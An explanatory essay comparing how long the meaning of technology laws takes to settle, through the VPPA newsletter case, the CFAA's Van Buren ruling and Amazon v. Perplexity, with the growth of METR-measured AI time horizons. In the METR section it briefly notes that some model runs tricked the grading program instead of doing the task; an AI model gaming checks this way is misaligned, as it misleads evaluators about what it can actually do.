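# How long technology law takes to settle, compared with the pace of AI progress

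## What does it mean for the meaning of a law to settle?

Technology law consists of the statutes, regulations and court rulings that govern computers, networks, data and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Legislatures write these laws in general terms, and for some time after a law passes nobody can be sure what the words cover. Courts and regulators work that out case by case, which can take years or decades while the technology keeps changing. It has for the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 and Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 provision on automated decisions. Comparing the speed of law with the speed of technology requires a way to tell when a meaning has settled, which is difficult, as a phrase from an American law about video rental shows.

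In 1988 the US Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act after a newspaper published a list of films rented by the household of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The Act bars a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing personal information about its consumers. It defines a consumer to include any "subscriber of goods or services from a video tape service provider", as quoted in the Supreme Court filing *Brief of Petitioner* (Hammack, 2026).

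Michael Salazar subscribed to a free email newsletter from 247Sports, a sports website owned by the media company Paramount. He also watched videos on the site while logged into Facebook, and alleges that a tracking tool on the page sent Facebook a record of them along with his Facebook ID. The suit dates from 2022 (Brodkin, 2026, *Supreme Court to decide how 1988 videotape privacy law applies*). The question is whether a newsletter counts among the "goods or services" that make its reader a consumer under the law. *Supreme Court to Resolve Circuit Split Concerning Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes two readings. Under the broad reading, a subscription to anything the company offers is enough. Under the narrow one, the subscription must be to something audiovisual, so a newsletter reader gets no protection.

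The phrase alone fits both readings, though its drafters need not have been careless. When Congress enacted the text in 1988, the words were clear enough for a shop that rented out cassettes. The doubt came with a kind of business that did not exist yet, and Congress could not settle in advance how the words would apply to a newsletter, an embedded video and a tracking tool.

### Rules and standards

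Legislatures can choose how much of a law's meaning to leave for later. A rule fixes its content in advance, usually as a number or a list, while a standard uses a word such as "reasonable" or "significant" and leaves the content open until somebody applies it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives a posted speed limit as an example of a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast, which Montana tried from 1995 to 1998, as an example of a standard.

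The usual economic account of the choice comes from Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, which compares who bears the costs and when. Rules cost more to create, because somebody must find out beforehand what speed is safe on which road. Standards cost more to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable and the court has to work it out afterwards. Kaplow also argues that if people can cheaply find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to match it than to match a standard that gets its content only after they have acted.

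Suppose that fixing a law's content in advance costs an extra amount R but saves an amount s each time somebody consults or applies the law. Over n uses, the rule is cheaper if n × s is greater than R. Traffic law easily meets this condition because millions of drivers use it every day. In a fast-moving field, n includes only the uses before the rule goes out of date, so a rule about a product that disappears in two years may never save enough to cover R.

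Dickinson favours broad wording and judge-made law largely because, when facts change faster than legislatures can react, courts applying general principles will usually respond sooner. But a broad standard leaves the courts to work out what it requires, and people have to guess until they do. Each binding ruling turns part of the standard into something like a rule for the next person, and this is largely how a law settles. The process can be very slow. The broad wording of the 1986 computer crime law, Dickinson's own case study of lawmaking gone wrong, divided the appeals courts for years before the Supreme Court ruled on it in 2021.

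Writing a law as a rule does not guarantee that its meaning will settle early, either. The 1988 definition of "consumer" is closer to a rule than to a standard, since it lists who qualifies and does not require anyone to judge what is reasonable. Courts still had to interpret it, because a rule has fixed content only for the cases its drafters had in mind.

### The American route

A US federal court decides what a law means only when somebody brings it a real dispute. The plaintiff files a complaint, and the defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every alleged fact were true. A judge can therefore face a pure question of meaning early in the case. If the motion fails, the case moves to discovery, where the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, often for a year or more. Either side can then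 ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the facts are not really in dispute. If neither side wins summary judgment, the case goes to trial.

The losing side can appeal, but normally only once the trial court has finished with the case. So a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss may have to go through the rest of the case before an appeals court considers the legal question. The appeals court's answer then binds trial courts only in its own region, or circuit. The Supreme Court can refuse most appeals and usually does. One of its main reasons for taking a case is a circuit split, in which two circuits disagree about the same federal law.

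A trial court in Tennessee dismissed Salazar's suit against Paramount in 2023 on the narrow reading, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in April 2025. Salazar had also sued the National Basketball Association on the same theory, and in that case the Second Circuit, which covers New York, adopted the broad reading in 2024. Salazar therefore counted as a consumer under the law in New York but not in Tennessee. Paul, Weiss counts four circuits that have ruled on the point, with the Seventh Circuit agreeing with the Second and the District of Columbia Circuit agreeing with the Sixth. In December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the basketball case, which left the broad reading in force in the Second Circuit. On 26 January 2026 it agreed to hear the Paramount case. It heard argument on 14 October 2026, according to a trade association statement, *Tech Industry Response as Supreme Court Hears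 Case Involving Privacy, Video Content* (Jones, 2026), and had not ruled by early December.

That makes more than four years for one question of law, without any discovery or trial. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case more than nine months after the Sixth Circuit's decision, and more than eight months then passed before the argument. Written briefs and the wait for an argument date take up much of such a period. But 34 of the 38 years since Congress passed the Act had gone by before Salazar even sued.

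### The European route

Disputes over EU law often start with a regulator. Under the GDPR, a person who objects to how a company handles personal data can complain to the national data protection authority, which investigates and decides. Either side can then challenge the decision in a national court. The person can also skip the regulator and sue the company.

A national judge who needs to know what an EU provision means can suspend the case and send a question, called a preliminary reference, to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Any national court may do this, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed generally must, unless the answer is already clear. The parties, the member states' governments and the European Commission may submit written arguments, and the CJEU may hold a hearing. If the case raises a new point of law, one of the Court's Advocates General usually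 publishes an independent opinion before the judges rule. The judgment interprets the provision but does not decide the dispute. The national court then establishes any facts still in doubt and applies the interpretation. The parties may be able to appeal that court's decision.

In the EU, a local court can send a question straight to the highest court, the CJEU, without waiting for appeals courts to disagree, and the answer binds courts in every member state. That should save years compared with the American route. But the question first has to reach a judge who is willing to ask it, and a regulator's investigation may come before that. The CJEU also often replies with criteria for the national court to weigh, which can leave much of the meaning open.

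### Cases that end without a ruling

Many suits end in a settlement between the parties before any judgment, which leaves the meaning of the law unresolved. The video privacy law shows how strong the pressure to settle can be. It provides for damages of $2,500 per violation, as Paul, Weiss note, and plaintiffs bring these suits as class actions, on behalf of everyone affected. A website with a million newsletter subscribers could face a claim for $2.5 billion. If the company has lost its motion to dismiss and cannot yet appeal, it has to weigh the price of a settlement against the cost of discovery and the chance of losing that much. If it settles, the next company gets no guidance, because the judge who approves a class settlement checks that its terms are fair to the class and doesn't have to decide who is a "consumer".

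Out-of-court settlements also affect which cases courts decide. A company that expects a long series of suits has reason to settle the ones it would probably lose and fight the ones it would probably win. Rulings may then come late and be based on unrepresentative facts. In Europe, a settlement can prevent a ruling even after a national court has referred a question to the CJEU. Because no dispute remains, the national court withdraws the question and the CJEU doesn't answer it.

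### Where to start and stop the clock

Settling time is the time from a law's enactment to the ruling or amendment that ends the main dispute over what a provision means. Both the start point and the end point are choices.

One could count a law's meaning as settled at the first appellate ruling, the earliest point at which an answer binds other courts. For the 1988 phrase, the earliest of the four rulings listed by Paul, Weiss came in 2024, which gives 36 years. But two circuits took the opposite view the following year, so this measure would treat the meaning as settled when the disagreement was just starting.

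A ruling from the highest court is a safer endpoint because it binds everywhere, but it can still mislead. If all the appeals courts agree, lawyers may stop arguing long before the Supreme Court rules, and it may never need to. A top court can also decide a case without ending the argument. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, reported that the justices seemed likely to side with Salazar, though several of them hinted at limits on suits of this kind. Even a clear win for Salazar would leave room to argue about which data count as personally identifiable.

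The definition above treats a law's meaning as settled when serious dispute on the core question ends, because that is what matters to people trying to obey the law, whichever institution ends the dispute. It counts amendments because a legislature can end a dispute by rewriting the disputed text. This test is somewhat imprecise, since people can reasonably disagree about which question is the core one and when doubt about it stopped being serious, and the dates they choose may be years apart. Tying the end to a particular ruling or amendment at least gives a date that others can check.

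The starting date makes an even bigger difference, so a figure for settling time is of little use without both of its dates. If the Supreme Court decides Salazar's case in the first half of 2027, the phrase will have taken about 39 years to settle counting from enactment, and about five counting from the filing of the suit. Counting from filing is better for measuring how fast courts work, or how far a technology can move while a case is pending. Counting from enactment is better for measuring how much had changed since the drafters chose their words, or how long people lived with an unsettled text. It can exaggerate the latter, because for much of the time since 1988 hardly anyone had reason to wonder about newsletters. For European laws, a third possible starting date is when the law begins to apply. EU lawmakers adopted the GDPR in 2016, but it applied only from May 2018, and no company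 could break it before then.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The worry behind such measurements is called the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the term in the subtitle of a book they edited in 2011. Dickinson takes the example of biotechnology from Marchant's chapter in that book. Biotechnology advanced rapidly, and regulators had to apply outdated statutes or improvise with guidance. Regulation is slow partly because US agencies must support a new rule with layers of analysis, take it through outside review and prepare for lawsuits. By the time the rule takes effect, the product it was meant for may have changed. On this account, lawmakers can either act before they have the facts or do nothing.

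The pacing problem usually refers to the delay in making law for a new technology. Settling time measures a further delay, from when a law is made until its meaning settles. A technology may therefore change faster than legislatures can write laws, and then faster than courts can interpret them. Neither delay necessarily does much harm.

An older argument suggests that speed alone would not solve the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, describes it as a trade-off between knowing what a technology will do and being able to influence it. A technology is easy to change early on, but its harms become clear only after people have deployed it widely and arranged their lives and businesses around it. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the argument,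 the right controls are easier to identify by then, but groups with a stake in the technology obstruct them. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) compares controlling a technology at this late stage to getting a genie back into its bottle.

A legislature that passes a standard tries to avoid the early half of this dilemma by acting while the technology is young and leaving the details to judges who will know more. But judges have to wait for a dispute, and disputes tend to come once a practice is common, so their answers fall in the late half. According to Ford, a ruling for Salazar could disrupt how tracking works across the internet. If a court had given the same answer before websites adopted these tools, the sites could have followed it far more easily.

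## How fast are AI capabilities changing?

The time a legal question takes to settle can be measured between court dates, even if lawyers disagree about which date to start from, but AI progress has no natural unit. Scores of 80% on two different tests are hard to compare, and researchers keep replacing tests because models come to pass nearly everything in them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit, instead measures progress in human working time. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs to do the task.

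### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes the procedure on a public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The procedure starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that checks the result, so nobody has to judge the work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the version that METR introduced in January 2026. A typical task is to write a particular function or to train a program that sorts data into categories.

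Before testing an AI on its tasks, METR hires professionals to do them and times their work. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people try a typical task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task.

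The AI model then tries each task six times, working alone and within limits on time and on the amount of text it handles. Each run ends in a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the checking program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Models usually pass short tasks and fail long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions. It simplifies to:

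p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. METR adjusts h and β until the curve best fits the model's passes and fails. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed about 80% of the time on one-hour tasks.

A model's time horizon is therefore much shorter when higher reliability is required. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

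The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

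### Doubling times since 2019

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Among the leading models, the horizon has grown exponentially, doubling over a roughly constant period. If that period is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

METR published its first plot in March 2025. The best model on it, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Growth seemed to have picked up in 2024, but METR had only a handful of models to judge by. In January 2026 it repeated the measurements with more long tasks and found a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released after 2023, or growth of about 6.9 times a year. Correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed the doubling time only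 slightly. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or growth of about ten times a year.

The seven-month figure averages over slower early years that the 4.3-month figure leaves out, and METR changed its tasks along the way, so the two figures don't show that the pace doubled in 20 months. Still, people who relied on the older trend have had to revise their forecasts. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after the previous record holder. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities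 (again)* (2026).

A rise from five hours to 12 in that time would mean a doubling every two months, but the 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66, and Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally.

### How far the numbers can bear weight

That interval is so wide mainly because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the tasks behind its original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. Even the enlarged set had none longer than 30 hours. METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, which Cotra notes was more common for the long ones. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

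Even when METR has timed humans on a task, the timings are noisy. METR estimated in its March note that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The choice of tasks matters even more, often changing a model's horizon by a factor of two in either direction. If METR had used only its private tasks, whose text is unpublished, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would have dropped from about 12 hours to just over seven.

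A model's measured time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, which is better than the model really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happens because a few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. For a similar reason, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the measure's limitations.

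In an October 2026 critique, Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data from 26 AI models determine the relationship instead. The result was close to METR's straight line, except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat: tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's plot.

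Nguyen and Fithian's revised curves predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's approach did. The estimates changed most for models of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. They barely changed for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. They are more concerned about the future, because tasks longer than a day may not stay on the line. If there is another flat stretch at those lengths, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability.

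METR treats task lengths, which are based on human timings, as exactly known. In late November 2026, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis that carries the uncertainty in those lengths through to the final figures. The horizons were fairly sensitive to the assumptions about timing. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

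If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error can change the growth rate only if it differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error that the public data cannot rule out: METR may have had its strongest people time the hardest tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

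For a comparison with the law, the growth rate matters more than the exact horizon of any one model, and it is also the more reliable of the two. If a doubling time of 4.3 months were off by 10% in either direction, annual growth would be somewhere between 5.8 and 8.6 times, which is a wide range but very fast even at the lower end.

### Work that a program cannot mark

These results apply to tasks that a program can grade. AI developers can train a model intensively on such tasks because the program provides unlimited feedback, which much other work lacks. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different absolute levels. It also reports that models score lower when people judge the work as a whole. METR compares its task times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster.

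The November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

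Some critics think METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam extrapolates METR's measure to September 2026 and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

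Naam converted the 26.7 hours from an index that combines many other tests, rather than taking it from a METR measurement, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the internal requests may also have been impossible to fulfil. These problems could make the 133-fold gap much smaller but are unlikely to eliminate it, and OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a small test by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which six models, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, tried real tasks from its staff. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

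Results on freelance work are more favourable. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real paid projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The projects are not graded automatically, so the rise is hard to attribute to the work being easy to check. Unlike much of an employee's work, however, a freelance project comes with a brief and ends in a finished product.

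AI has improved even faster at mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems run by Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

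Neither percentage can be converted into a doubling time. The freelance score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but it cannot triple again because it is capped at 100%. The scores are evidence that the rapid improvement in METR's trend extends beyond software, at least to mathematics and self-contained paid projects. The evidence that it extends to ordinary office work is much weaker.

### Capability is not adoption

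Capability is what a model can do when somebody tests it, while adoption is who uses it, how much and for what. A model can be far more capable than its predecessor on the day it is released, even though almost nobody is using it yet.

Reliability is one reason for a delay. A bank that wants a model to decide on loan applications needs it to be right much more than half the time. It would want something closer to a 99% horizon, which METR does not publish because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects that horizon to grow at a similar rate, but from a much lower level. Companies also have to fit a model into jobs that depend on colleagues, customers and unwritten knowledge.

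Most legal disputes over technology arise from its use, because a plaintiff has to point to something that somebody did. The tracking tool in Salazar's suit over the video privacy law mattered because a popular website had installed it, even though it was not cutting-edge technology in 2022. A crude scoring system that handles a million applications may well lead to more lawsuits than an advanced model that a few researchers are testing.

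A tenfold rise in the time horizon brings courts few new questions until the new abilities reach products that people use. How soon that happens depends on price, trust and habit as well as on the models. Some legal questions, however, arise whether or not anyone uses the model. Copyright suits over training data concern what a developer copied to build it, and some AI laws apply once the computing power used in training passes a set threshold.

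## Why did the main dispute over the US computer crime law last until 2021?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. For years, American courts disagreed about whether it also criminalizes using a computer with permission but for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court answered that question on 3 June 2021, more than 34 years after Congress wrote the disputed wording. The dispute grew because computers spread into offices and homes, not because of a leap in what they could do. Their spread brought millions of people under a law that Congress had written for far fewer.

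### From a few computers to nearly all of them

Congress passed the first version of the law in 1984, mainly to protect classified information, financial records and government computers. It punished people who broke in and people who had permission to use a computer but used it for "purposes to which such authorization does not extend". In 1986 Congress replaced those words with "exceeds authorized access", which means using permitted access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

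The 1986 Act still applied mostly to computers that the federal government or banks used, and to offences involving computers in more than one state. Two amendments then made the phrase "exceeds authorized access" matter to many more people, though Congress left its definition unchanged. In 1994 Congress let victims sue, so cases no longer depended on a prosecutor. In 1996 it extended the law to "protected computers", which include any computer used in interstate commerce or communication, and so nearly every machine on the internet.

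Employers often used the right to sue. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, cites a count by the researcher Jonathan Mayer in which half of the civil suits filed through 2012 were between employers and current or former employees. The threshold for suing is low, since a plaintiff can usually qualify by showing $5,000 of losses within a year, including the cost of responding to the incident.

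### Two readings

Suppose a bank lets a clerk open customers' accounts for work, and the clerk opens a neighbour's account out of curiosity. On the broad reading, the clerk has exceeded authorised access, because the bank gave permission only for work. On the narrow reading, the clerk has not, because the neighbour's account was among those the clerk could open. The bank can fire the clerk under either reading, but under the narrow one the clerk would break this law only by getting into something off limits, such as the payroll files.

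The broad reading lets whoever writes the rules for a computer decide what is a federal crime. In 2008 prosecutors used the CFAA against Lori Drew, who had bullied a teenager through a fake MySpace account before the teenager committed suicide. Their case relied on the fact that fake accounts broke MySpace's terms of use, according to Reason's *Supreme Court Places Limits on What Actions Violate Federal Hacking Law*. A jury convicted Drew, but a judge threw out the verdict in 2009 because it turned a breach of contract into a crime.

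Eight appeals rulings between 2001 and 2015 show how the courts divided.

| Year | Case | Circuit | Reading | What the users did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Explorica | First | Broad | Used a former employer's confidential information to copy its tour prices from its website |
| 2006 | Citrin | Seventh | Broad | Wiped a work laptop before leaving to start a business |
| 2009 | Brekka | Ninth | Narrow | Emailed company documents to a personal account |
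| 2010 | John | Fifth | Broad | Passed on bank customers' details for use in fraud |
| 2010 | Rodriguez | Eleventh | Broad | Looked up acquaintances in a government benefits database |
| 2012 | Nosal | Ninth | Narrow | Downloaded a recruitment firm's data for a former colleague's rival business |
| 2012 | WEC Carolina | Fourth | Narrow | Downloaded company documents and used them for a competitor |
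| 2015 | Valle | Second | Narrow | Looked up a woman in a police database with no work reason |

The Seventh Circuit based its reasoning in Citrin on employment law. An employee who acts against the employer breaches a duty of loyalty, and so loses permission to use the employer's computer. In Nosal, the Ninth Circuit worried that the broad reading could turn ordinary behavior into a crime, since many employers forbid personal use of work computers and many employees play games or watch sports highlights on them anyway.

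The date of the first clear split is debatable. The Ninth Circuit refused to follow Citrin in 2009, but its decision and Citrin both mainly concerned the neighbouring words "without authorization". The courts had clearly split over "exceeds authorized access" by April 2012, when the full Ninth Circuit rejected the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits' view in Nosal. From then on, an office worker who ignored a computer policy risked a federal charge in Atlanta but not in San Francisco.

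### Van Buren v. United States

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had access to a database of licence plates. A local man offered him money to find out whether the owner of a certain plate was an undercover officer. The man was secretly working with the police, and the plate was fictitious. Van Buren ran the search, although he knew from training that his department barred using the database for "an improper purpose". A jury convicted him under the CFAA. The Eleventh Circuit, which had already taken the broad reading in Rodriguez, upheld the conviction in 2019.

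The Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three. Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion depended largely on the word "so" in "entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in those circumstances", so any limit that the computer's owner had clearly communicated would count. Barrett took it to refer to the only method already mentioned in the sentence, using a computer. On her reading, the only question is whether the user had a right to get the information through the computer. An employee who may read a file on paper but not open the electronic copy would break the law by opening that copy.

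Barrett also argued that the two parts of the offence should be read consistently. Even the government accepted that whether somebody enters a computer "without authorization" does not depend on their purpose, so it would be odd if purpose mattered once they were inside. She applied a "gates-up-or-down" test to both parts, which considers only whether a user can enter the system and whether they can enter a particular area of it. On the government's reading, an employee could lawfully take information from a folder for one reason and commit a crime by taking the same information for another. Barrett added that this reading would make millions of people criminals, including anyone who used a pseudonym on Facebook.

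Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. Thomas argued that permission normally comes with a purpose. A valet, for example, may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride. That is how most people understand permission, and it is the best argument for the broad reading. The majority could reply that the 1984 law had expressly punished use for unauthorised purposes and that Congress removed those words. But a 1986 Senate committee report described the change as a way to simplify the language, so the drafters may not have realised that they were changing the law.

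### Where the 34 years went

The law took about 34 and a half years to settle, counting from the enactment of the 1986 text to Van Buren. Counting from the first clear split, it took nearly 12 years if the split dates to Brekka, or about nine if it dates to Nosal. The Supreme Court's own procedure took up little of that time. SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* dates the petition for review to 18 December 2019, less than 18 months before the ruling.

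The earliest of the eight appeals rulings came 15 years after enactment. For much of that time, few people had reason to wonder whether breaking an office policy could be a crime, because only prosecutors could bring a case until 1994 and the law left out most computers until 1996. The delay from the 1996 amendment to 2021 is about 25 years, which is probably a fairer figure for how long the law's wording caused problems.

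Nearly eight more years passed between Explorica and Brekka. Appeals courts can split only over cases that reach them, and employers' suits against departing staff rarely did. Such a case is often no longer worth pursuing once the employee returns the files or the two sides agree on a payment. Employers could usually sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets as well, so a court could decide who won without saying much about the CFAA.

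After Brekka, the Supreme Court took another decade to accept a case. Ohm notes that it had earlier declined to take up the circuit split. The government did not ask the Court to review Nosal. WEC Carolina asked for review of its own loss, but the case was dismissed in January 2013, before the justices decided whether to hear it. The government had some reason to leave the split alone, because it could keep using the broad reading in the circuits that accepted it, and a loss at the Supreme Court would end that use nationwide.

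Congress could have ended the dispute at any time by rewriting one definition. Its best-known attempt followed the death of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who had downloaded millions of academic articles from the JSTOR library through a university network. Federal prosecutors charged him under several laws, including the CFAA, and he died by suicide in January 2013 while awaiting trial. That June, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced Aaron's Law, which would have deleted "exceeds authorized access" and limited the offence to knowingly getting around a technological or physical barrier.

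Aaron's Law never reached a vote, and neither did a second version in 2015. In January 2015 the White House proposed the opposite change, which would have written the broad reading into the statute by covering access for a purpose that the user knows the owner has not authorised. Congress did not pass that either. Lawmakers who agreed that the definition was unclear still disagreed about what it should say, and people who were content with how the existing text applied in their own circuit did not need Congress to act.

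### What counts as a gate?

In Van Buren, the Court held that a user's purpose is irrelevant if the user is allowed to access that area of a computer. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether only technical limits, such as a password, can put an area off limits or whether "contracts or policies" can too. If written terms are enough, a website could make opening a page a potential crime simply by announcing that certain visitors may not open it.

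Ohm predicted that courts would seldom go that far. The terms of use in past cases nearly all restricted why or how people used a site, and Van Buren rules out limits of that kind. A gate also suggests something a visitor can see, unlike a clause deep in unread terms. But Ohm thinks a cease-and-desist letter, a lawyer's formal demand to stop, should be able to close a gate. Such a letter refuses entry as clearly as a password does, and the statute's wording doesn't give ten hours of programming more weight than ten hours of legal work.

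Andrew Sellars thinks the message is less clear than that, because a site that sends such a letter while leaving its pages open to everyone is both refusing and allowing access. Ohm is responding to Sellars's defence of web scraping, which means using software to copy web pages in bulk. Journalists and researchers scrape pages as well as companies, so the threat of prosecution can deter work that benefits the public. Sellars's objection is strongest for pages that anyone can open without logging in.

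hiQ v. LinkedIn concerned pages of that kind. hiQ, a data company, copied public profiles from the professional networking site LinkedIn. LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter in 2017, and hiQ sued for a ruling that it was not breaking the law. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage, holding, as the law firm Proskauer summarises it, that opening data on a generally public site is not access "without authorization". After Van Buren, the Supreme Court sent the case back, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result, because a page open to the whole web has no barrier to access.

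hiQ still lost. In November 2022 the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and a month later the two companies settled, with a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ. After five years of litigation, scrapers had a helpful appeals ruling on the CFAA, and websites had learned that contract law could get them much of what they wanted without it.

In May 2022 the Justice Department went further than the Supreme Court had, but only for its own prosecutors. It told them to bring "exceeds authorized access" charges only where computer code or settings, rather than a contract, terms of service or workplace policy, close off the forbidden area. For prosecutions of insiders, this comes close to what Aaron's Law would have enacted. The department also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. They may still treat a clear written demand to stop as ending all of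 a person's authorisation to use a computer. The policy does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and a later administration can withdraw it.

Private plaintiffs have had less success suing over violations of office rules since Van Buren. According to Proskauer, the Third Circuit held in NRA Group v. Durenleau in August 2025 that breaches of workplace computer policies do not create liability under the CFAA. The question is close to settled for employees, but much less so for someone who enters a password-protected account with the account holder's permission and against the website operator's wishes, as an AI shopping agent does.

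### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit had faced a similar conflict in 2016, in Facebook v. Power Ventures. Power Ventures ran a service that logged into people's Facebook accounts with their consent and gathered their contacts and messages. The court held that breaking a site's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. But Power Ventures kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from the company, and the court held that this later access violated the CFAA despite the users' consent.

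The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such products. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant's traffic. Amazon could not easily build a technical barrier against software that looked like an ordinary shopper, so the contractual limit and the technical one were hard to separate. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October 2025 and sued in November.

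On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's accounts while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* describes how the order closely followed Power Ventures in reasoning that Amazon's customers could not give Perplexity permission once Amazon had expressly refused it.

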